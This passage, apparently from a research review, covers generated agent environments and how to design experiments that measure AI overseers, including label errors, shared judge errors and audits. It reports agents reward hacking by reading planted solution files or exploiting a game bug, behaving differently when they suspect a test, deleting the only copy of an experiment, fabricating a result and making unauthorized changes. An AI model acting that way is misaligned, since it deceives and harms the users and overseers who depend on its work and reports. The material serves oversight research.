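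Counting topics is simpler, but the count depends on how narrow the categories are. The 1,978 environments in *Agent-World* fall into 20 broad categories, 50 narrower ones, or more than 2,000 at the finest level, which is about one per environment. A new topic also may not involve a new kind of task. For example, booking a vet and booking a massage both require finding a qualified person who is free.

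Wang and colleagues also looked for duplicated code and found no two functions from different environments whose structures were at least half alike. This is surprising for a collection of 35,062 tools, many of which must do routine things such as fetching a record by its ID, so the comparison may have missed simple matches. They compared names using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either. The average for tool names was 0.004. If each full name counts as one item, `get_product_by_id` and `get_track_by_id` have nothing in common by this measure, although they do the same job.

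The count of unique tools in the General Agent corpus probably has the same weakness. Prime Intellect reports 8,159 tools across 1,040 domains, but 78% of the tools and 66% of the 2,222 record types occur in only one family (the set of tasks grown from a single seed). The methods for making tasks hard vary much less. Each family must use at least five of the same nine methods, so any two families share at least one. An overseer may therefore see the same few difficulties repeated across about a thousand domains.

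### Testing AWM's agents on other benchmarks

Training agents on a collection of environments indirectly tests its variety, because an agent trained on a collection that is too repetitive should learn its quirks and do poorly elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained agents on 526 AWM environments with 3,315 tasks, then tested them on three existing benchmarks. They compared these agents with others trained on EnvScaler's environments or in a world that GPT-5 simulated using AWM's tasks and tools. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from the same model without this training. There is no 14B agent for EnvScaler because its developers did not release one.

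| Model size | Training world | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | AWM | +9.6 | +6.7 | +0.6 |
| 4B | EnvScaler | −0.9 | +13.1 | −1.7 |
| 4B | Improvised | +0.6 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| 8B | AWM | +12.1 | +7.0 | +4.5 |
| 8B | EnvScaler | −17.0 | +13.0 | −1.1 |
| 8B | Improvised | −1.3 | +4.9 | −0.6 |
| 14B | AWM | +8.9 | +2.3 | +3.9 |
| 14B | Improvised | +6.4 | −5.3 | +2.2 |

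AWM training raised every score, though some of the gains are small. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply about 179 tasks, so the 8B agent solved eight more after training and the 4B agent solved one more.

AWM also beat the improvised world in all nine comparisons. Both used the same tasks and tools, so this is evidence that a consistent state helps, but not that variety does.

EnvScaler did best on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing tasks used to build EnvScaler may overlap with that benchmark. The training method could also explain the difference, because Song and colleagues first had EnvScaler's agents imitate a stronger model, including in conversations with a simulated user, whereas AWM's agents never practiced talking to a customer.

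The large changes on BFCLv3 may come more from the format of the tool calls than from the environments. Wang and colleagues required agents to list the available tools first, then pass the name of the chosen tool to a second, general-purpose tool. AWM's agents had used this procedure throughout training, while the untrained models and EnvScaler's agents had not.

Researchers at Renmin University and ByteDance later tested the same 8B models in their own setup, with a newer version of the benchmark, and reported the results in *Agent-World*. On the category of function calls known as "non-live", the scores were very different:

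| 8B model | Wang and colleagues' test | *Agent-World*'s test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.6% | 90.2% |
| AWM | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| EnvScaler | 33.7% | 88.5% |

Both AWM's gain and EnvScaler's loss almost disappeared. Across the whole newer benchmark, the untrained model averaged 40.4%, AWM's agent 40.0% and EnvScaler's 47.6%.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that format mattered. Their untrained 8B model scored lower on the BFCLv3 tasks with the fewest tool calls (53.6%) than on those with a medium number (60.0%), possibly because it struggled with the procedure itself. AWM training added 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and only 1.1 on the hardest. But if the agents trained in the improvised world practiced the same procedure, it is hard to explain why the 4B agent barely improved and the 8B agent got slightly worse.

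The improvement on τ²-bench held up better in the later test, where AWM training raised the 8B model's score from 26.2% to 34.4%, close to the original result. AWM training made no difference on MCP-Mark, another test with tool servers. The testers had an interest in the outcome, since they were presenting a rival system and five of them had also worked on EnvScaler.

### Adding more environments

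When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on only ten AWM environments, its performance dropped severely. Training on 100 environments gave large gains, and training on 526 gave further gains. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples at the expense of general skills. But ten AWM environments contain at most 100 tasks, so having few tasks may have done as much harm as having few environments. A cleaner experiment would compare 100 tasks from ten environments with 100 tasks from 100 environments.

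In *Agent-World*, the average score on four selected parts of existing benchmarks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, with smaller gains after that. About half of the improvement came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The starting scores match those of an untrained model, while the full training also included imitating 40,000 episodes from a stronger model, so the increase reflects those demonstrations as well as the environments.

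Song and colleagues' 4B model improved fastest over the first 20 environments and more slowly after that, while Wang and colleagues saw damage with ten. Different training methods may explain why these results seem to conflict. Song and colleagues' model was imitating a stronger model in this experiment, and good demonstrations may teach useful habits even in a few settings. Wang and colleagues' model had to learn from its own attempts.

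Song and colleagues also tested whether training works better on environments that resemble the benchmark. They ranked their environments by how close the embeddings of the topics and tools were to those of BFCL's multi-turn environments, then trained one model on the more similar half and another on the less similar half. The two models got nearly the same overall score, and both scored well above the untrained model. This suggests that the models learned general ways of using tools, and that embedding distance is a poor guide to which environments to add.

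### Evidence from code and websites

Fu and colleagues compared OpenSWE with SWE-rebench, an older collection that covers about a quarter as many repositories. They trained models on a selection of GLM-4.7's successful episodes from each. These are the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified when they worked through the SWE-agent software:

| Training source | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
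| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

Training on OpenSWE gave both models higher scores than training on SWE-rebench, though the difference was much smaller for the larger model. OpenSWE has more than twice as many tasks as the version of SWE-rebench used here, as well as more repositories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Fu and colleagues also found that scores kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, but this trend doesn't show how much each additional repository contributed.

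OpenSWE training also improved some results outside software engineering. The 72B model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 60.4% to 72.6%, while the 32B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 83.6%. Both started as base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so some of the improvement in mathematics may come from learning from GLM-4.7 how to set out an answer.

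Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that repairing generated websites improves training. They trained a small model on 350 of their generated sites and tested it on 75 others with different page templates and task conditions. Models trained on repaired sites did better than models trained on the same number of unrepaired ones. With the full repair system, the model completed 58.7% of test tasks. Without the reviewer that looks for missing steps and controls, the share of tasks that could be completed fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the model's success rate fell to 38.5%. The test sites came from the same generator, but they also report better results on three existing web benchmarks.

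Broken environments can therefore cancel some of the benefit of having more environments. To justify building six detailed replicas, Awadallah and colleagues similarly argue that the diversity of environments matters more than the volume of data, and that shallow environments add little however many episodes they supply. They cite two other papers in support. Fara-1.5's scores can't show whether they are right, because the developers changed the underlying model, the agent that produced the demonstrations and the success checks along with the environments.

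### Why transfer is weak evidence for oversight research

A collection can be useful for training even if its outcome labels are poor. Prime Intellect trained a base model on 4,417 episodes that GLM-5.1 had produced on General Agent tasks. The model's BFCLv3 score rose from 18.9% to 52.3%, and its score on part of MCP-Atlas, a test with real tool servers, rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. Prime Intellect did not filter the episodes, so errors in the success checks could not have affected these results.

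Transfer is also weak evidence that the episodes differ in ways that matter to an overseer. An agent can learn to search records and follow instructions from tasks in which every failure is obvious, and this would raise its benchmark scores. But those tasks would be useless for comparing two good overseers, because both would catch every failure.

### How many independent tasks a collection contains

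Tasks in the same environment share its database, tools and bugs. If an overseer misunderstands a booking rule, they will probably misjudge several tasks that depend on it. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of each household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of tasks per environment, and r is the correlation between an overseer's results on two tasks from the same environment. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

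The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m results has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². If the results were independent, the variance would be mσ². The design effect is the first variance divided by the second. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would measure the overseer's accuracy equally well.

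The table applies this to four collections, with one episode per task and three assumed values of r:

| Collection | Tasks | Environments | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,900 | 3,570 | 1,820 |
| General Agent | 4,504 | 1,040 | 3,860 | 2,700 | 1,690 |
| OpenComputer | 1,000 | 33 | 406 | 146 | 64 |
| AutoForge | 1,078 | 10 | 170 | 48 | 20 |

If r is 0.2, AWM's 10,000 tasks are equivalent to about 3,570 independent tasks, and the 1,000 tasks in OpenComputer's 33 applications are equivalent to about 146. For an overseer who is right 80% of the time, the margin of error on OpenComputer would be about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 1,000 tasks were independent.

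Writing more tasks for the same applications would hardly help, because as m grows, the effective number of tasks approaches the number of environments divided by r. If r is 0.2, 33 applications count as at most 165 independent tasks, and six FaraEnvs as at most 30.

The correlation probably differs between collections. AWM's ten tasks per application are meant to cover different functions, while General Agent's tasks are successive versions of one seed. In General Agent's day spa, the second and fourth extensions both depend on noticing a massage's pressure rating. An overseer who learns to check that field will do better on both, so r may be higher for General Agent than for AWM.

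The formula also assumes that different environments are independent of one another. GPT-5 wrote all of AWM, and GLM-5.1 wrote the General Agent corpus, so each model's habits and misconceptions can recur in every application it wrote. Suppose results on two tasks from different environments have a small correlation q, because the same model wrote both. With N tasks in total, the design effect becomes

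1 + (m − 1)r + (N − m)q.

If r is 0.2 and q is 0.01, AWM's design effect is about 103, and its 10,000 tasks count as only 97 independent tasks. This correction applies if the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about agents' work in general, not only in applications generated by GPT-5. Generating more applications with the same model wouldn't solve the problem, but using several models would reduce it. AWM's pipeline also ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5, although all three models would still follow the same instructions.

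### Realism and recognition

An agent may behave differently in software that it recognizes as a test, for example by taking more care than it would with a real customer's money. Its failures in the test would then be a poor guide to how it fails in ordinary use, even if every outcome label were correct.

Generated applications may give an agent several clues that they aren't real. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EnvScaler doesn't imitate the slow responses, network problems and error patterns of real systems. AWM's databases hold far fewer records than a business with real customers would have. Noronha and colleagues report a score of 78 for the realism of AutoGym's interface, but an application with a convincing interface can still contain implausible data or an oddly convenient request.

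None of the training experiments measured whether agents noticed such clues. Higher benchmark scores can't show whether they did, because a benchmark is also a test. An agent that behaves better whenever it suspects a test could do well in both training environments and benchmarks and still behave worse in real use.

A more direct experiment would give a model equal numbers of records from generated and real applications and ask it to tell them apart. A score well above the 50% expected from guessing would show that the model can recognize artificial settings when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or acts on it. Testing for a change in behavior would also require running the same tasks with and without the clues that the setting is artificial.

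Overseers can recognize an artificial setting too. An overseer who suspects that the prenatal massage is a trap will check its pressure rating, which a spa manager reviewing an ordinary day's bookings might never do.

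## What an oversight experiment needs from a generated episode

Besides varied tasks, an oversight experiment needs correct labels, because wrong ones distort the overseer's score. It also needs informative episodes, because some reveal far more about an overseer than others.

### From task to verdict

The experimenter generates tasks, tests their success checks on known solutions, and has a strong agent attempt each task in a fresh copy of the environment. The software saves the final state and a record of everything the agent did and saw. The success check assigns an outcome label, which the experimenter hides from the overseer. The overseer reads the instruction and the record, using any tools the experiment allows, and approves or rejects the work. The overseer's measured accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels.

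Cuadron and Gupta carried out most of this procedure with coding agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests based on tests that the projects' developers had added over time, and the same tests were used to check for success.

An agent could fail such a task because the request left something out. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had two models attempt every request without seeing the tests, and at least one model solved 78% of them. The researchers checked the rest for behavior that the tests required but the request didn't mention, then either rewrote the request or kept it if they judged it difficult but fair. Models from three families also had to accept the final wording, and the developers' own code had to pass every test.

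The agent works in one container, and the grading program runs the hidden tests in another. The agent submits its work when it judges the request complete, and it never sees the test results. The ten agents completed 66% to 84% of their requests. Cuadron and Gupta call a submission that fails the hidden tests a silent miss, and an overseer's main job is to catch these.

Each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, and agents failed about twice as often when that code was already broken. Carrying code over is realistic, but an overseer would have to separate new mistakes from inherited ones. Starting every episode from a verified state avoids this problem.

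### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose the overseer is right with probability a, and the label is wrong with probability e. Suppose also that e is the same for correct and incorrect work, and that the label's errors are independent of the overseer's. A verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

In the test of 120 desktop episodes by Wei and colleagues, the checking programs disagreed with people 5.8% of the time. With that error rate, an overseer who is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 85.4% of the time, and a perfect overseer would score 94.2%. Solving for a gives the correction:

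a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

Label errors also multiply the measured difference between overseers by 1 − 2e. If two overseers truly scored 80% and 85%, the measured gap would be 4.4 points instead of 5. Detecting it with separate episodes for each overseer would take about 1,340 episodes per overseer, up from 900.

Real checks are often lopsided. As an illustration, take the rates that Yin and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra's checks before any filtering, 67.4% of correct solutions accepted and 94.6% of wrong ones rejected. With 1,000 episodes, half of them correct, such checks would assign these labels:

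| Ground truth | Labeled pass | Labeled fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 337 | 163 |
| Incorrect | 27 | 473 |

A perfect overseer would match 810 of the labels and score 81%. About a quarter of the episodes labeled as failures (163 of 636) are actually correct, so an experimenter studying how overseers miss failures would be using many episodes that contain no failure.

Lopsided errors in the labels can also rank two overseers in the wrong order. An overseer who approves 90% of correct work and rejects 90% of incorrect work is right 90% of the time and would score 74.8% on these labels. A stricter overseer who approves 80% of correct work and rejects 98% of incorrect work is right 89% of the time but would score 76.6%, because the check that produced the labels is also strict.

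The agent's pass rate needs a correction too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for a language model that grades answers, and the same algebra applies to a program. If the true success rate is θ, and the check accepts a share q₁ of correct work and rejects a share q₀ of incorrect work, the reported pass rate is

p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

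In the example, the check reports a pass rate of 36.4%, and the formula recovers the true 50%.

Correcting the overseer's score requires the share of passed episodes that are really correct, P, and the share of failed episodes that are really correct, F. In the table these are 337/364 = 0.93 and 163/636 = 0.26. If the overseer approves a share A of the passed episodes and a share B of the failed ones, then

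approval rate for correct work = [(1 − F)A − (1 − P)B] / (P − F)

approval rate for incorrect work = (PB − FA) / (P − F).

These formulas assume that the overseer is no more likely to reject a correct episode if the check also rejected it, and that the same is true of incorrect episodes.

### Mistakes that the overseer and the check share

That assumption is doubtful when language models write the task, write the check and judge the work. If the model that wrote the day spa's hardest task had wrongly treated the prenatal massage as gentle, its check would have accepted that booking. An overseer that made the same mistake would have approved the booking, and the experiment would have counted the verdict as correct.

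Let c be the share of episodes in which the overseer and the label are both wrong. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

m = 1 − (1 − a − c) − (e − c) = a − e + 2c.

Measured accuracy is therefore too high whenever 2c is greater than e, which means that the overseer shares more than half of the label's errors. For an overseer who is right 90% of the time, with 5.8% of labels wrong, the results are:

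| Share of label errors that the overseer also makes | Measured accuracy | After the standard correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Half | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| All | 95.8% | 101.8% |

Independent errors make every overseer look worse, but they can be corrected for. Shared errors can make a poor overseer look good, and the standard correction then raises the estimate further. This problem is obvious if the corrected estimate is impossible, such as 101.8%, but easy to miss if it is plausible, such as 95.2%.

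Medical researchers know this effect from evaluating tests against an imperfect reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of infections and the reference test detects half. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to detect 96%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was no better than a coin toss and a reference that was wrong in 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. The two would agree 80% of the time. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports that the available correction methods all performed poorly when errors were dependent.

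Language models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so choosing the best available model for every role may make their errors more alike.

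Giving each role a separate conversation makes the roles only partly independent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent can inherit a misreading from the first agent's code or notes, and that two copies of one model share the same training data. It is still an open question whether separate conversations are enough or the models also have to differ.

### How many episodes people should audit

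In an audit, people determine the ground truth for a sample of episodes. The 5.8% error rate for OpenComputer's desktop episodes comes from 7 disagreements in 120, so its 95% range is about 3% to 12%. This range makes the correction to an overseer's measured accuracy imprecise. A measured accuracy of 85.4% corrects to about 88% if the error rate is 3% and about 97% if it is 12%. Estimating an error rate near 5.8% to within 2 points takes about 530 audited episodes.

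An error rate measured on one agent's episodes may also be wrong for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied a language model that graded biology answers. The grader's q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models could reverse which one appeared better and give a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

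Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated the same problem with four agents. A single correction gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking of all four agents in 250 attempts. When people audited a random sample of each agent's episodes, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

Their method works even if the errors are shared, because it relies on random selection instead of assumptions about the errors. Adapted to an overseer's accuracy, the estimate is

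â = (1/n) Σ [Dᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Hᵢ − Dᵢ)].

Here Dᵢ is 1 if the overseer's verdict on episode i matches the outcome label, and Hᵢ is 1 if it matches the auditor's finding. Rᵢ is 1 if someone audited the episode, and φᵢ is the probability that the experimenter selects it for an audit. The formula adjusts the measured accuracy by the average error found in the audit.

For example, suppose an overseer matches 930 of 1,000 labels. People audit 120 randomly chosen episodes and find seven wrong labels. The overseer made the same mistake in five of these and was right in the other two. The adjustment is (2 − 5)/120, or −2.5 points, so the estimated accuracy is 90.5%, with a margin of about 4 points either way. An audit of only the episodes where the overseer and the label disagreed could have found the two wrong labels where the overseer was right, but not the five shared mistakes.

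The auditors shouldn't see the label or the overseer's verdict, and they need more options than pass and fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a review of 150 failed episodes that separates real agent failures from false rejections, broken tasks and cases that lack evidence. An experimenter can keep the real failures, correct the labels on the false rejections, and remove the broken tasks.

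The audit should also cover every label the experiment uses. For *ATBench* (2026), five reviewers examined all 1,000 generated records of agents' actions and changed only five safe-or-unsafe labels. But they revised at least one detailed label, such as the source of the risk, in 129 of the records still classed as unsafe, or about a quarter of them. The safe-or-unsafe labels would have been reliable enough for most purposes without the audit, but an experiment on whether overseers can explain what went wrong would have needed it.

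### Which episodes the overseer should judge

An experiment needs three kinds of episode. In an honest success, the agent really did the task. In an honest failure, the record clearly shows that the agent fell short, for example because it ran out of steps or reported a problem. In an apparent success, the agent presents the work as complete but has missed a requirement or cheated.

Suppose 1,000 episodes include 900 honest successes, 70 honest failures and 30 apparent successes. An overseer who rejects only the honest failures is right 97% of the time but catches none of the apparent successes. Reporting the overseer's accuracy separately for each kind of episode exposes this problem.

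If overseers give probabilities instead of verdicts, the experimenter can adapt the method Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use to compare truthful and deceptive agents, which takes the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. An overseer who gave honest successes a probability of 0.8 and apparent successes 0.6 would score log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. An overseer who gave both the same probability would score 0.

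Apparent successes are the hardest episodes to label. Hidden tests catch silent misses, but reward hacking passes the success check by definition, so the experimenter needs another way to detect it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) solves this by planting opportunities to cheat and using a program to flag each use. Its Hack-Verifiable TextArena adds a simulated file system to 21 text games. In single-player games, the agent may find a file containing the solution, or source code with a bug it can exploit. In two-player games, it may find its opponent's instructions, or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads.

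Each episode has two labels, one for whether the agent won and one for whether it used a planted hack. The experimenter can use these labels to identify an apparent success that involved a hack, without needing a judge. Across 12 models, agents used a hack in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Planted bugs had the highest rate of use, at 34.8%.

Hacking also became more common as the games got harder, in most of the models and games that Roth and colleagues tested. They made the word game Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. In one two-guess game, a model read the source code and found that the program completes a short guess with letters from the secret word, so it planned to enter a single letter and learn the rest. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the trend is more reliable than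 the hacking rate for any one combination.

Harder tasks therefore tend to supply fewer honest successes and more apparent ones. If the experimenter took honest successes from easy tasks and apparent successes from hard ones, an overseer could score well by rejecting anything that looked difficult. Using both kinds of episode from the same task prevents this. For a task with pass rate p, the chance that k attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

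1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With four attempts this is 87.5% at a pass rate of 50%, but only 34% at a pass rate of 90%.

The flags don't establish intent. Merely opening the solution file counts as a hack, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might open it out of curiosity. Their standard instructions tell the agent that it can use the file system and don't forbid it from reading other files. When they explicitly prohibited cheating, agents hacked less often but didn't stop. The prohibition is worth including in an oversight experiment, even though it leaves fewer episodes with hacks, because it makes the remaining hacks clear violations.

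Models should also start each game with no memory of earlier ones. In series of ten games, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so later cheating added little new evidence.

### Work that passes and still does harm

An agent can reach the requested final state but cause damage on the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes two runs that their success checks scored as solved. In one, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. In the other, it made up a result instead of computing it. An overseer would be right to reject either run, but an oversight experiment that used these checks as ground truth would count the rejection as a mistake.

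Unauthorized changes are common enough to affect the results. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which contains 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task has a goal check and an authorization check, which compares every change the agent made with a list of changes the user permitted. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage fails the authorization check if it also comments on a related internal ticket.

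Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also included an unauthorized change. If the label only records whether the goal was met, an overseer who correctly rejects these runs will be scored as wrong. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and there was no goal to fail. Without those tasks, the rate of unauthorized changes in runs that met the goal was 4.1%. The authorization check is also only as accurate as its list, and it doesn't measure how serious a change was.

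Other violations leave no unauthorized change in the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches a correct final state by breaking a mandatory rule, such as one requiring an identity check. It also notes that an agent can update a database correctly and then misinform the user about the update. Detecting either violation requires checking the agent's actions and messages as well as the final state.

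### A specification

The following plan would suit an experimenter who wants to compare two overseers.

1. Define correct work before running anything. Record separate labels for the goal, authorization, required procedure and the truth of the agent's final report, and tell the overseer which of these to judge.
2. Choose tasks from many environments and more than one generator, ideally with one task per environment. Test each success check on the untouched environment, the reference solution, valid alternatives and deliberately wrong solutions. Have a person inspect any task that no agent has solved.
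3. Use models from different developers to write the tasks, write the checks, act as the agent and act as the overseer. Where a program or an existing human solution can supply the answer, use that instead of a model.
4. Run the agent at least four times per task, each time with a fresh environment and no memory of earlier attempts. Save the full record and the final state. Plant detectable opportunities to cheat in some of the tasks, and prohibit cheating in the instructions.
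5. Collect about 600 honest successes and 600 apparent successes, matched by task where possible, and about 100 honest failures to confirm that the overseers notice obvious problems. Have both overseers judge the same episodes. If they disagree on 15% of the apparent successes, about 470 are enough to distinguish an 80% detection rate from an 85% one, and the rest leave some room for wrong labels.
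6. Remove anything from the record that would reveal the label, including test results, reward values and the names of planted files that the agent never opened. Give both overseers the same information, tools and time.
7. Audit a random sample of at least 500 episodes, without showing the auditors the labels or verdicts. Episodes where an overseer and the label disagree can have a higher chance of selection, as long as every episode has some chance and the experimenter records it.
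8. Fix the number of episodes in advance. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals after every episode, the intervals contained the true values throughout in only 53.5% of simulations.
9. Report each overseer's accuracy for the three kinds of episode, before and after the audit's adjustment, along with the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Calculate the margins of error by environment or code repository instead of by episode. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, with eight equally good systems and ten tasks from each repository, treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped them by repository.

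## How well overseers judge episodes whose outcome is known

No published experiment follows that whole plan, but several follow large parts of it. The closest was designed to test success checks for generated desktop tasks.

### People, a program and a model judge the same episodes

Wei and colleagues compared verdicts on 120 OpenComputer episodes. The checking programs matched the human verdict in 113 of them, and the model acting as judge matched it in 95, or 79%. The model had more help than most overseers would get, because it worked from the same checklist as the program. For each item, it used the agent's reasoning and actions to find the most relevant steps, examined the screenshots from those steps, and could request more. It agreed with people on 92.2% of individual items, compared with 97.3% for the program. But the average task has about seven items, and an error on one can reverse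 the task's verdict.

The judge missed small visual details, such as formatting applied to the wrong selection or an edit in a partly collapsed panel. When the evidence wasn't on the screen, which was common in developer tools and the 3D graphics program Blender, the judge had to guess.

The programs' lead of 18 episodes is due in large part to repairs that used a language model's verdicts to find faulty checks. Before those repairs, the programs agreed with people on only about 102 of the same 120 episodes. Wei and colleagues had also excluded the 17 tasks with visual requirements that a program couldn't check, and a model might have done better on those.

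The overall agreement rate also doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. If these episodes succeeded as often as GPT-5.4's did across the benchmark (68.3%), an overseer who approved everything would have matched about 82 of the human verdicts, only 13 fewer than the model did. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a pipeline for generating training episodes for agents that use a screen, measures false acceptances separately. People reviewed 100 episodes that a model had accepted and agreed with it on 87. The other 13 were false acceptances, most of them borderline. The sample included no rejected episodes, so it doesn't measure how many successful episodes the model rejected.

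### Letting the overseer inspect the environment

If missing evidence causes many of the errors, giving the judge access to the environment should help. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 516 episodes from 155 tasks, which they adapted from existing benchmarks for web search, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web search tasks, they replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could examine with tools.

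People labeled most of the search answers, and six models labeled the rest by vote. For files, databases and office software, the benchmarks' own programs assigned the labels and people corrected them.

Shi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

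| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools raised both scores by about 13 points. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 31 points on presentation slides but less than 2 on databases. Access to tools made up for much of the difference in ability between models, but GPT-5-mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5-mini's score rose to 76.0 at medium effort but fell back to 73.8 at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better when it reasoned at length.

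The absolute scores are harder to interpret. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, an overseer that approved everything would have an F1 of 67. Without tools, eight of the 13 models scored lower than that. These eight weren't necessarily guessing, because a strict judge that approved 40% of the successes and none of the failures would score only 57.

Shi and colleagues deliberately included long successes and short failures among the office episodes in AJ-Bench, a precaution worth copying. Successful office episodes tend to be shorter than failed ones, so a judge could otherwise do well by counting steps.

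Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, ran the opposite experiment by hiding part of the record. They used about 2,200 labeled cases from four existing benchmarks, including ATBench, whose records are generated. Seven models judged each case with the full record and again with part of it hidden. The models lost 31% of their correct verdicts when a single summary action replaced several steps, and about the same share when a second agent did some of the work out of sight. They lost 20% when the earlier history was removed.

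Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Some losses were refusals to decide rather than mistakes, especially when the judge had to cite its evidence first. Refusing is a reasonable response to a missing record, but an experiment that allows only "approve" or "reject" would not detect it. The loss rates also overstate the fall in accuracy, because they leave out any wrong verdicts that became right.

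### Choosing the best of several attempts

An overseer can be useful by picking the best of several attempts at a task, without giving a verdict on any of them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among attempts by stronger models. The tasks came from existing benchmarks, whose success checks supplied the labels.

A model asked for a score from 1 to 5 often gives two attempts the same number. Kwok and colleagues instead used the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

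R = Σ p(v) × v, summed over the possible scores v.

If the model assigns one attempt a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, that attempt scores 4.7. Another attempt, with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, scores 4.6. An ordinary judge would give both a 5. The full method averages the weighted score, R, over several criteria and repeated runs.

In one task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two results. The other never compared them on the real database, and its query was wrong. Over 100 trials, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. Using the probabilities gave 69 correct choices, and a 20-point scale gave 77.

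The effect on task success was smaller:

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the overseer gained three of the eight tasks that a perfect overseer would have gained. On SWE-bench Verified, it achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

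Given one successful and one failed attempt at a Terminal-Bench task, the method ranked the successful one higher in up to 78% of pairs. This figure measures a different ability from the 79% agreement of OpenComputer's judge, because a selector only has to rank attempts against each other and would still choose one if they had all failed.

### Finding failures in long episodes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested whether overseers can tell that a single episode failed and where it failed. The team collected 2,518 episodes from three existing benchmarks and selected 1,423 of them for a test called TRAVERSE. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each episode, and a third settled disagreements.

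Six models then judged the episodes, and the table shows the results for two of these models. The last column gives the F1 of an overseer that flags every episode as failed. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

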